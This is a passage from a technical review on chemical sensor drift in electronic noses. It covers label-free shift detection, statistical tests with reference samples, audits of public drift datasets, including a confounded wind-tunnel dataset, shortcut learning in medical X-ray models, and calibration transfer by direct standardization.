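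Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly. If the classifier starts with loss α₀, a measure of error that also penalises narrow margins, then with unlimited unlabelled data the loss after T steps is at most

β^(T+1) α₀, where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

Here ρ is the size of each step and 1/R is the margin. Since β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles at every step. An initial loss of 1% gives a bound of at least 64% after five steps. The loss itself can also grow exponentially. The paper constructs a case in which it rises from 1% to at least 50% in 14 steps. If the classes are perfectly separable and the starting classifier makes no errors, the loss stays at zero. A later analysis, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), derives a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps. Real data are rarely as unfavourable as the worst case, and in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues small steps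 worked better than a single jump.

Gradual observation could even resolve the exchange of patterns, because self-training could follow each group of readings to its new place if the two groups slowly circled each other and never came close. If they passed through the same point, it would be impossible to tell from the readings which group was which afterwards. The condition about class proportions is also hard to meet in the field, where one odour may disappear for weeks while the electronic nose's sensors continue to age.

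### Restrictions that make detection possible

The impossibility proofs allow any change, but real sensors change in limited ways. Suppose the operator knows that drift only multiplies each sensor's response by some factor, which is the same for every gas. In the two-sensor example, the ratio of sensor 1's response to sensor 2's is then always four times as high for gas A as for gas B. If both gases are present, the group of readings with the higher ratio must be A. The operator could relabel the worn sensor's readings correctly without any reference samples, and the two gases could not exchange patterns.

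This is probably the best reply to the theorems, but it depends on an assumption about chemistry that the unlabelled readings may not confirm. Schultealbert and colleagues tested a poisoned sensor that had lost much more of its reaction rate for acetone than for hydrogen, so one factor did not fit both gases. Crossed cables would also break the assumption.

Several recent methods rely on more general restrictions. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample many alternative versions of a network's last layer, all plausible given the training data, and measure how much the most divergent one disagrees with the working model. Their monitor raises an alarm if new inputs produce more disagreement than nearly all batches of familiar data did.

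The idea would catch the worn sensor. The rule that uses only sensor 2 fits the training data as well as the original classifier does, but the two disagree about every new reading from gas A. With false alarms held below 10%, the method achieved these detection rates on real data:

| Shift | 10 unlabelled samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
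| A newly collected version of an image benchmark | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 samples. The method avoided needless alarms on hospital records from successive half-years in which the model's performance hardly changed.

The accompanying proof assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same before and after the shift. If the patterns change places, this assumption fails, and the disagreement and alarm rate don't change. Nguyen and colleagues also identify a failure that can occur when the assumption holds. If the alternative models already disagreed with the working model at least as much on the old data as on the new data, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, and more samples don't help. They suggest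 using a more accurate original model, which leaves less room for such disagreement.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then track how often it flags new inputs. The second model doesn't have to predict error accurately to be useful. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in error, yet it flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. They created the shifts by removing certain subgroups from the training data and later bringing them back, so the relation between inputs and answers did not change. Many sensor faults are harder to detect because they do change that relation.

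Their guarantee against false alarms requires that wrongly flagged inputs become no more common, on average, than at the start. It does not ensure that the monitor will detect a harmful shift. If the patterns were exchanged, every flagged answer would be wrong, so the condition would hold. But the flagging rate would not change, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

Knowledge about where the samples come from can sometimes replace labels. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) analyses two unlabelled batches that contain the same two classes in different proportions, π₁ and π₂. For any bounded function h of the readings, the difference between the batch averages is

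E₁[h] − E₂[h] = (π₁ − π₂)(E_A[h] − E_B[h])

Applying this to sensor faults is an inference, but a simple one. For example, an operator might take the two-sensor device to one site where 80% of samples are gas A and another where 20% are. Let h be 1 for the reading (2, 1) and 0 otherwise. The average of h at the first site minus its average at the second is +0.6 for a sound instrument and −0.6 for one with exchanged patterns. The operator must know which site has more of gas A, and the instrument must be in the same state at both. As the proportions become more alike, the difference shrinks towards zero, and the paper reports that performance falls towards chance.

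*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) suggests that the basic limit still holds. It considers classifiers that return a list of possible labels and guarantee, for each class, a probability that the list contains the true one. When inputs and labels may shift together, no method can meet that guarantee without labels and still give useful lists. The proof again uses a second labelling that fits the same unlabelled inputs. A method that meets the guarantee under both labellings must include labels that are wrong under the real one. Stronger guarantees need further assumptions, and the old data and new inputs alone do not determine how nearly those assumptions hold. The paper also reports moving a model between data sets recorded with different sensors. The model's thresholds failed, but the failures did not show what kind of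 shift had caused them.

Unlabelled data are still useful. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the samples a learner needs can be unlabelled. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. For electronic noses, a label-free monitor seems most useful as a prompt to run reference samples, because it takes little effort to run, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the nose is still accurate.

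### The cost of checking with known samples

Dolin and colleagues propose testing directly whether performance on labelled samples has fallen below a required minimum. The cost of such a test is easy to calculate. If a classifier has error rate p and the n reference samples are independent, the chance of at least k errors is

P(K ≥ k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

Suppose the normal error rate is 5% and the operator wants to catch a rise to 20%. With 50 reference samples and an alarm at 6 errors, the test catches the rise about 95% of the time and gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. The table compares this design with a smaller and a larger one.

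| Reference samples | Alarm at | False alarms (error rate still 5%) | Rise to 10% caught | Rise to 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 errors | 8% | 32% | 79% |
| 50 | 6 errors | 4% | 38% | 95% |
| 200 | 16 errors | 4% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Small deteriorations take many samples to detect. A test with 50 samples would miss a doubling of the error rate more often than not, and even one with 200 would miss it about one time in seven. Gross failures take far fewer samples to find. The classifier with the worn sensor gets every sample of gas A wrong, so one sample is enough if the operator picks gas A. A test with five samples drawn at random from equal numbers of A and B would miss the fault only about 3% of the time, but a test with 50 samples of gas B alone would produce no wrong labels.

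These figures assume that the samples are independent. Fifty readings from one bottle provide much less information than one reading from each of fifty bottles, because an error in preparing the single bottle affects all fifty readings. The samples must also resemble what the instrument measures in use. If every reference gas comes dry from a cylinder, the test could miss errors that occur only in damp air.

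Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. An operator who ran the 50-sample check every week on a sound instrument would expect about two false alarms a year and have an 87% chance of at least one. Amoukou and colleagues describe a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses labelled samples and limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of use. After each new sample, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the average error so far. It raises an alarm only if that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerance. Control charts, which industry uses for routine checks, also track results over time.

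The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs no assumption about the kind of shift, whereas every label-free monitor does. But it requires the true answers for inputs the system meets in use, and an electronic nose in the field rarely has those. Prepared reference samples are the practical substitute. They can reveal that a sensor has changed, but if the odours at the site have changed, a classifier could identify every reference sample correctly and still misclassify the air at the site.

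## Laboratory experiments over months and years, and audits of them

Finding out how drift affects an electronic nose's answers requires passing known gases through the same instrument for months or years. Few laboratories have done this and published the data, so most of the evidence comes from three public datasets.

| | San Diego | Wind tunnel | 62-sensor dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2012 | 2013 | 2025 |
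| Sensors | 16 | 72 | 62 |
| Substances | 6 gases | 10 gases | 3, in five solutions |
| Measurements | 13,910 | 18,000 | 700 |
| Duration | 36 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| Order of substances | Random, by its makers' account | Separate blocks | The same every day |
| Public files | Features only | Raw signals and times | Raw signals and times |

The order in which an experiment presents gases matters because, when each gas has its own place in the schedule, a classifier can score well by recognising the state of the sensors at that time instead of the gas.

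### Three years in San Diego

Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015), in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, describe how the San Diego experiment worked. Sixteen commercial metal-oxide sensors, four each of four models, sat in a small airtight chamber. A computer mixed one of six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol or toluene) into dry air at 5 to 1,000 parts per million. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of clean air, then 100 seconds of gas, then 200 seconds of recovery. Flow, humidity and heater voltage stayed constant, so most of the drift should come from the sensors. According to Warner and colleagues, the experimenters also exposed the sensors to other, interfering chemicals between batches, which probably added to the contamination.

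The published data consist of 128 features for each measurement, in ten batches ordered by time. The smallest batch has 161 measurements and the largest has 3,613. The dates are uncertain. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives January 2007 to February 2011 and calls this 36 months, though it is 50. Zhang and Zhang give January 2008 as the start, which would make the period 38 months.

Gases are easy to tell apart within a single batch. The repository lists tenfold cross-validation results for the first nine batches. In this procedure, a classifier trains on nine tenths of a batch and is tested on the remaining tenth, until every tenth has been tested. The classifier, a support vector machine, places the boundary between two categories where it leaves the widest margin. Its accuracy was 98.9% in batch 1 and at least 99.4% in each of the others, including 100% in batch 9, more than two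 years into the experiment. The aged sensors' signals therefore still separated the gases, but they no longer fitted boundaries drawn earlier.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network, designed for portable chemical detectors, on the first of ten batches of gas-sensor data. The network correctly identified 92.6% of held-out samples from that batch, but an average of only 38.7% across batches 2 to 10. Random guessing among the six gases would be right about 17% of the time.

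Some of that fall may come from how the team prepared the data. To remove slow drift, they subtracted each sensor's median reading within each batch. But the median also depends on which gases a batch contains, and their proportions vary widely between batches. Ammonia makes up 43% of batch 2 but only 7% of batch 4, and batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene at all. Subtracting the median could therefore have shifted the readings for reasons unrelated to the sensors.

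More training history helps a great deal. When Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of network on all the batches before the one being tested, average accuracy rose to 89.0%, though it fell to 77% on batch 10, which came six months after the latest training data. Warner and colleagues got similar results with a different network and without toluene. Their average accuracy was 86.9%, but accuracy on batch 10 was only 73.7%, even after training on 9,077 labelled measurements.

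### Weighted votes and a memory of earlier batches

One way to use older data is to train a separate classifier on each batch and let them vote. Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, who recorded the San Diego data, proposed this in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). The combined answer after T batches is

h_T(x) = β_1 f_1(x) + β_2 f_2(x) + … + β_T f_T(x)

where f_i is the classifier trained on batch i and β_i is the weight of its vote. In the version that Warner and colleagues rebuilt, each weight equals the classifier's accuracy on the most recent labelled batch. The assumption is that the next batch will resemble the last one.

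Suppose three classifiers score 60%, 70% and 100% on the latest batch. Their weights, scaled to add up to one, are 0.26, 0.30 and 0.43. If the two older classifiers label a sample as ethanol and the newest labels it as acetone, ethanol wins the vote by 0.57 to 0.43. Outvoting the newest classifier helps when it has learned a quirk of its own batch, but hurts when the sensors have changed so much that both older classifiers are out of date. The newest classifier also has an unfair advantage, because it is scored on the batch it was trained on.

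Warner and colleagues compared two ensembles against two single networks. They trained each method on all batches before the one shown, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test batch | Months | Ensemble of support vector machines | Ensemble of networks | Single network | Network with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 69.8 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 77.7 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
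| 5 | 16 | 63.1 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 21 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 93.4 | 67.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 79.4 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 36 | 55.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| Mean | | 76.4 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |

Ensemble voting gave no overall advantage here. A single network trained on the pooled data beat an ensemble of similar networks by about three points on average and by four on the last batch. The ensemble of support vector machines was the best method on batch 8 and by far the worst on batch 10.

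Weights chosen for the next batch also go out of date if the classifier has to work for longer. Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, tried to predict how the weights should change. For each labelled batch, they searched through combinations of weights to find the most accurate one. They then fitted a curve to each classifier's best weights over time:

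C_i(w) = c / (e^(aw+b) + e^−(aw+b)) + d

Here w is the date, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve is meant to be a hump that peaks on the date when the experimenters recorded the classifier's own batch. To classify a future sample, the method takes each weight from its curve.

Accuracy still declined, but more slowly than with the fixed weights and other ensembles that Liu and Tang tested. They plot the accuracies without listing them, so it's hard to quantify the delay in months or percentage points. Accuracy on batches 9 and 10 rose as they extended the training data from four batches to eight, especially on batch 10, the more distant of the two.

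The extrapolation is fragile, however. With five training batches, each curve's four constants were fitted to only five points. Liu and Tang had specified that the curves should stay positive, but for month 36 the method gave the classifier from batch 4 a weight of −0.76, so a vote for ethanol from that classifier would count against ethanol.

Warner and colleagues took a different approach with their context network, which receives a summary of how the sensors have changed. The summary starts with one labelled sample of each gas from an early batch and is updated with one of each from every later batch:

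h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

In this formula, x_t holds the labelled samples from batch t, h_t is a list of ten numbers that summarises the batches so far, and training sets the weights W and b. The network classifies a new reading using both the reading and the latest summary. In principle it can learn that the same pattern indicates acetone on a new array but ethanol on one that has aged in a certain way.

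Context improved accuracy slightly, by 1.3 percentage points on average and 2.6 points on batch 10, which removes about one error in ten. It helped most in the later batches, where there was more history to summarise, but slightly reduced accuracy on batch 6.

These methods use no samples from the batch being tested, but they all need labelled samples of every gas from the batches before it. They can lengthen the time between recalibrations, but someone still has to keep supplying known gases.

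### One array and many protocols

Published accuracies for the San Diego data are hard to compare, even for the same method. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) lists the ensemble of support vector machines at 87.8% on batch 3 after training on batches 1 and 2. Warner and colleagues trained their version on the same two batches, but left out toluene and rescaled the features in their own way, and got 69.8%. The sensors and measurements were the same, so the 18-point gap comes from differences in software or data preparation. It is larger than most gaps between competing methods.

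Rankings can also reverse from one batch to the next. In the 2019 comparison, an ordinary neural network beat the ensemble on batch 3, 98.6% to 87.8%, but lost to it on batch 4, 83.8% to 90.6%. Batch 4 has only 161 measurements, so the second gap is 11 measurements.

*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* criticises this literature on several grounds. Most recent studies rely on the San Diego data, so their methods may have become fitted to its peculiarities. Its six gases are fairly easy to tell apart, and they were delivered one at a time from a controlled supply to a single device. Researchers also divide the batches in different ways, and many report only one run. New studies still use the same data. For example, *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (August 2026) uses the ten batches to test a network modelled on the olfactory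 system and compare it with the 2012 ensemble and other methods.

The review recommends repeating tests on several random selections of test data and checking for statistical significance. That would help, but the number and kind of repeats matter. To compare drift corrections for classifiers first trained on batch 1 alone, Kim and colleagues used five partitions of the data and a test that compares two methods on each partition. Even if one method wins on all five, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so no difference in that comparison could have met their threshold of 0.05. Their comparison with training on all earlier batches used 30 partitions and did not have this limit. Warner and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times, but they varied the network's training and not the sensors. Repeats on one array cannot show how another would age, because even sensors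 of the same model age differently.

It is also unclear how much of the fall between batches is drift. The gases and their concentrations vary from batch to batch, and Fonollosa and colleagues mention that an experimental error lowered the concentration of some samples, mainly in batch 7. Simple mistakes can also go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues attribute their network's poor results on acetaldehyde to there being only 30 acetaldehyde samples among the 445 in batch 1. The dataset's own tables list 98 for acetaldehyde and 30 for ethylene, so the team probably swapped the two names. This wouldn't change the overall accuracy, but it would change which gas the network identifies poorly.

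### Naming the gas before its release

The most serious problem was found in a different dataset, which Vergara and other co-authors published in 2013. They placed 72 metal-oxide sensors, on nine boards of eight, in a wind tunnel and released ten gases upwind. They varied the distance to the source, the wind speed and the sensors' operating voltage, and repeated every combination 20 times. Each of the 18,000 recordings lasts 260 seconds, with the gas released 20 seconds after the start.

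Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, used the recording times in the file names to show that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. The sensors' clean-air readings drifted in the meantime, so each gas ended up with its own baseline. The original description of the dataset could be taken to mean that the gases came in random order.

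This is confounding, where the category varies with something else, here the date, and a classifier can use either one. Dennler and colleagues measured the effect by training a support vector machine on a tenth of a second of signal at a time. They trained it on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. From the first tenth of a second, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. From 40 seconds onwards it was always right, which would have looked like perfect gas recognition without the earlier figure.

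The random split made this possible because it put recordings from the same block into both the training and test data. The training data therefore included every baseline that appeared in the test data.

Subtracting the baseline, the usual precaution, was not enough. The team subtracted each sensor's first reading from the rest of its curve, which reduced accuracy at the start to chance. But five seconds into the recording, still 15 seconds before any gas, accuracy was again clearly above chance. The sensors were also drifting during each recording, in ways that differed between blocks, and subtracting a fixed value cannot remove later changes. Drift was strongest in the middle of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated. Dennler and colleagues suspect that slow recovery from earlier gas and permanent poisoning of the sensors both contributed.

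They then looked for cleaner data. They chose methanol, ethylene and butanol, which the experimenters had recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and switched to a board that had drifted less. Without baseline subtraction, a classifier still identified the gas in about 75% of the recordings before it arrived, and accuracy hardly improved afterwards. With subtraction, accuracy stayed near the 33% chance level until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%.

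That last figure is probably the most trustworthy of the set, but it isn't the true accuracy of the full array. The chosen board was off to one side of the plume and may have received less gas, which would make the task harder. The figure does show how much results can change when a classifier has to rely on the gas.

Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the recordings to test gas classification, at least one of which reported 100% accuracy. None described subtracting the baseline, and only four described rescaling the data. The team did not rerun their analyses, partly because few of the researchers had shared their code, so nobody knows how much each result was inflated. Studies that used the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are unaffected, because they relied on turbulence and did not try to identify the gas.

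The warning has been slow to spread. The 2026 review calls the wind-tunnel recordings an ideal testbed for methods that must cope with drift and a changing environment, but does not mention the separate blocks. It cites Dennler and colleagues, but for a supposed problem with gas concentrations in the San Diego data, which their paper does not examine.

The audit was possible only because Vergara and his co-authors had published the raw signals and the time of each recording. Jordi Fonollosa, one of those co-authors, also helped write the audit. The public files for the San Diego data give features without individual times, so outsiders cannot check in the same way whether the order was random. If it was less random than described, the near-perfect results within batches would be the most doubtful, because cross-validation puts measurements from the same period in both the training and test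 sets. Tests on later batches would be less affected, since a clue that depends on the sensors' state in one month is unlikely to work in another.

### The same mistake with X-rays

Medical AI has a well-documented counterpart, although connecting the two is an inference. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could tell which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could easily guess the diagnosis from the institution.

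Ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every image with pneumonia ranks above every image without it. A network trained to detect pneumonia reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

The team also tested the cause directly by selecting training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions. The network then did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's results improved at those two institutions but not in Indiana. No comparable experiment is possible with the wind-tunnel recordings, because no single gas was recorded throughout the 16 months.

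In *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images* (2021), Maguolo and Nanni ran the nearest equivalent of classifying clean air. They blacked out the centre of each image, which hid most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. The results were similar to those with complete images. In both fields, it takes little effort to remove the part of the input that should contain the answer and check whether accuracy falls to chance.

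The problem persists. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues examined 13 medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and written discharge summaries. They found that clues left by how the data were collected inflated accuracy estimates by as much as 20% on average. By measuring the influence of those clues, they could predict accuracy on outside data to within 4% on average.

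Such a mistake may stay hidden longer in medical imaging than in electronic-nose research. A hospital's images may keep the same recognisable style for years, so a classifier that relies on that style can go on looking accurate in the hospitals that supplied its training data. A classifier that relies on a sensor's baseline should start to fail sooner if someone tests it on later recordings, because the baseline keeps moving.

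### Better test data, and a year with 62 sensors

Dennler and colleagues recommend, above all, measuring a reference gas at short intervals to show how far each sensor has drifted. They also advise presenting gases and other settings in an approximately random order, so that category doesn't correlate with time. Where that is impractical, they recommend repeating the whole series on separate occasions and taking the training and test data from different occasions. They also call for publishing the temperature, humidity and exact time of each recording.

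This last precaution limits how far to follow the 2026 review's advice on random test selections. Drawing them from the whole wind-tunnel dataset would repeat the same error in each selection, and the small variation between results would be falsely reassuring. Researchers can follow both recommendations by first separating the periods and then drawing repeated random samples from the later one.

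Wörner and colleagues followed some of this advice in their 2025 dataset. It covers 39 measuring days over 12 months, usually with 18 measurements a day, and includes the raw curves, the times and the conditions inside the sensor chamber. The samples were ethanol in water, and two concentrations each of diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol dissolved in the same ethanol solution. The sensors are tin-dioxide nanowires that work under ultraviolet light, unlike the heated sensors used in San Diego, so the two arrays may age differently.

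The team measured baseline drift with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the clean-air readings divided by their mean. It was between 0.4% and 1.2% within a single day, depending on the sensor, and between 26% and 41% over the whole year. A sensor's variation within a day was almost unrelated to its variation over the year.

Wörner and colleagues measured each sample three times, in the same order every day: ethanol, weak diacetyl, strong diacetyl, ethanol again, weak 2-phenylethanol and strong 2-phenylethanol. They fixed the order to minimize influences other than long-term drift. This makes the days comparable, but it also ties each substance to a time of day and to the sample before it. Any residue from weak diacetyl, for example, would always affect the first measurement of strong diacetyl.

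Testing on later days does not remove this clue, because the later days follow the same order. The small variation within a day suggests that the effect is modest, but in the wind tunnel even short-term drift was enough to identify gases. The repeated ethanol samples could be used to check for the problem. If a classifier could tell the morning's first ethanol samples from the later ones using only clean-air readings, the data would contain information about when in the day each sample was taken.

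*LDAC-Net*, published in 2026, applies a recent approach to this dataset. The simplest form of it replaces each reading with its change since an earlier one:

d_t = x_t − x_(t−p)

where p is the lag, for example 100 seconds. A baseline shift that stays constant during the measurement cancels out. The method's network learns how to combine four lags, from 25 to 150 seconds, instead of relying on one that a person has picked. It also rescales each sensor's curve by that curve's own mean and spread, which compensates for a uniform loss of sensitivity.

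Rescaling can make gases harder to tell apart. In the earlier example with two sensors, the strength of one response relative to the other distinguished ethanol from acetone. If software gives every sensor's curve the same spread, that difference disappears, and only the shape of the curves can identify the gas. *LDAC-Net* therefore lets the network restore some of the original level. On another dataset, with 50 foods and spices, removing this ability cut accuracy from 68.2% to 54.2%. The absolute level of a signal evidently carries information about the substance as well as drift, so removing all of it discards useful information along with the drift.

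The researchers trained the models on the earliest days of the 62-sensor data and tested them on the latest. With three substances, chance accuracy is about 33%.

| Model | Raw signal | After subtracting the reading 100 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network that ignores time order | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Convolutional network | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| Recurrent network | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Transformer | 56.3% | 61.2% |
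| *LDAC-Net* | 70.6% | Not applicable |

A fixed subtraction improved three of the four standard models by three to nine points, and the learned version outperformed them all. Within a year, it still misidentified nearly three in ten samples, even in a laboratory with only three substances to choose from. The result for *LDAC-Net* also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and all the runs used the same array and the same division of the days.

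## Experiments in recalibrating with few known samples

Labelled samples can reveal faults that unlabelled readings cannot, but collecting them takes a lot of work. In *Realization of a network of electronic noses*, Lotesoriere, Bax and colleagues trained two electronic noses at the fence of a waste treatment plant, each on more than 100 odour samples collected in five campaigns over a year. Repeating that work whenever the sensors change would be impractical.

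Chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement, has several methods for keeping an old model in use with only a few new reference samples. Many come from near-infrared spectrometry, which analyses substances by how they absorb light and needs similar corrections when a laboratory changes instruments. Most rely on reference samples, called transfer samples, that the operator measures on both the old and new instruments, or on one instrument before and after it drifts.

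### Correcting the answer

Slope-and-bias correction, which the magazine Spectroscopy describes as the traditional method, leaves the readings alone and adjusts the model's output. The operator measures a few transfer samples and fits a straight line:

c_old = a + b × c_new

Here c_new is the concentration the model now reports for a sample, and c_old is the concentration it originally reported. If two samples that originally read 30 and 70 now read 20 and 40, then b is 2 and a is −10. A later reading of 30 would be corrected to 50.

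This works only if the same output always needs the same correction, whatever gas produced it. In the earlier example with two sensors, gas A gave the readings (2, 1) and gas B gave (1, 2). Poisoning changed these to (0.6, 1) and (0.3, 2). The classifier uses the first reading minus the second, which has gone from 1 to −0.4 for gas A and from −1 to −1.7 for gas B. A slope of 1.54 and a bias of 1.62 restore both differences, so both gases get the right label. But gas B at half strength now gives (0.15, 1), a difference of −0.85. The correction turns this into 0.31, so the classifier wrongly labels the gas A.

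Rudnitskaya reviews two experiments that compared slope-and-bias correction with other methods on electronic tongues, which are sensor arrays for liquids. Slope-and-bias correction was the least effective method in both.

### Correcting the readings

Direct standardization corrects the readings before they reach the model. Let X_old hold the original readings of the transfer samples, with one row for each sample and one column for each sensor, and let X_new hold the new readings of the same samples. The method looks for a matrix F such that

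X_new F ≈ X_old

The least-squares solution is F = X_new⁺ X_old, where X_new⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_new. The pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse when X_new is invertible.

With two sensors, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the transfer samples are one sample of gas A and one of gas B. With a semicolon between rows,

X_old = [2, 1; 1, 2]

X_new = [0.6, 1; 0.3, 2]

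The determinant of X_new is 0.6 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9, so its inverse is

(1/0.9) × [2, −1; −0.3, 0.6]

Multiplying this by X_old gives

F = (1/0.9) × [3, 0; 0, 0.9] = [3.33, 0; 0, 1]

The correction multiplies sensor 1's reading by 3.33, which is right for a sensor with 30% of its sensitivity left, and leaves sensor 2's reading unchanged. The half-strength sample of gas B becomes (0.5, 1), and the classifier labels it correctly.

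Direct standardization can also repair drift that makes two gases exchange patterns, which no analysis of unlabelled readings could detect. If gas A now gives (1, 2) instead of (2, 1), and gas B now gives (2, 1) instead of (1, 2), the same calculation yields F = [0, 1; 1, 0], which restores the original readings.

The choice of transfer samples matters a great deal. Suppose the operator of the poisoned array uses only gas A, at normal and double strength. The new readings are (0.6, 1) and (1.2, 2), the determinant is zero, and infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly. The pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest entries:

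F = [0.88, 0.44; 1.47, 0.74]

This corrects gas A exactly. But it changes gas B's reading from (0.3, 2), which the classifier labeled correctly, to (3.21, 1.60), which it labels as A with more than 99.9% confidence.

### A window of neighbouring channels

Piecewise direct standardization estimates the old instrument's reading in each channel from only a few of the new instrument's channels. It comes from near-infrared spectrometry, where Kowalski, Veltkamp and Wang patented a method for the University of Washington under the title *Calibration transfer for analytical instruments*. A spectrum may have hundreds of channels, one for each wavelength, and neighbouring channels give similar readings. If the new instrument's wavelength scale is off by half a channel, the old reading in channel 50 is roughly the average of the new readings in channels 50 and 51, and a distant channel such as 90 adds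 nothing useful to the estimate.

For 100 channels, direct standardization has to estimate 10,000 coefficients, while a window of three channels reduces that to about 300. With fewer coefficients, a matrix estimated from a small set of transfer samples is less likely to fit those samples but fail on others.

The sensors in an electronic nose have no natural order, so sensor 4 may have nothing in common with sensor 5. Rudnitskaya says this is why researchers more often use direct standardization for sensor arrays. A window of one sensor still makes sense because it corrects each sensor separately. In the two-sensor example, gas A alone would then be enough to find the factors of 3.33 and 1, which would also be right for gas B. But this works only if each sensor has lost the same share of its response to every gas, which was not true of the sensor that Schultealbert and colleagues poisoned.

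### Laboratory gases need few transfer samples

In *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using Direct Standardization*, Fonollosa Magrinyà, Fernández Romero and colleagues (2016) tested direct standardization on five identical units with eight metal-oxide sensors each. They exposed every unit to ethanol, ethylene, carbon monoxide and methane, and built the models on data from one unit. Direct standardization mapped the other units' signals to those of the first. It also mapped later signals from a single unit back to its earlier behaviour, but only days had passed, so the experiment gives little evidence about sensors that have aged for years.

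According to Rudnitskaya, the units measured each gas at ten concentrations, and the transfer set had two concentrations of each gas, or eight samples in total, though her summary table gives five. Direct standardization and piecewise direct standardization produced smaller errors than the other two methods compared.

Rudnitskaya describes a related experiment in which Fernandez and colleagues changed the temperature instead of the unit. They measured ethanol, acetone and butanone with twelve arrays of three sensors, then shifted the temperature by up to 50 °C in either direction. They tried 2 to 12 transfer samples. Piecewise direct standardization needed 5 to reach a low error, while direct standardization needed 11.

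Rudnitskaya also describes work by Yan and Zhang, who used six samples (acetone, hydrogen and ammonia at two concentrations each) to transfer models from one portable electronic nose to two others. Their version of piecewise standardization gave less weight to the sensors that it corrected poorly. Errors in estimated concentration fell to as little as a third of their uncorrected level, but the share of correct labels improved less. Rudnitskaya concludes that classification tolerates drift better than concentration estimates do.

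These experiments used pure gases or simple mixtures that a laboratory could reproduce exactly. Other transfers in her review needed far more samples. One team used 27 mixtures of sulphur gases to transfer a model for pulp and paper plants, and another used its entire calibration set of 138 samples to link two electronic noses with different types of sensor.

### Breath needs many more

Breath is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, especially the breath of people with a disease whose chemical signature is unknown. In *Modular Breath Analyzer (MBA)*, Jaeschke, Padilla and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether ordinary breath samples from the study could serve as transfer samples. Fifteen people aged 17 or 18 breathed into three nominally identical analysers after a 12-hour fast, and again four hours after eating a hamburger. They did this on three days, a week apart. The classifier used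 18 sensor signals to predict whether a person had eaten.

A classifier trained on the first device reached an AUROC of 0.89 on that device, but only 0.73 and 0.76 on the other two. The team then tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 transfer samples, picked with the Kennard–Stone algorithm to cover the range of readings. The algorithm starts with samples at the extremes and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen. For example, from candidates with readings of 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, it would take 1 and 10, then 5.

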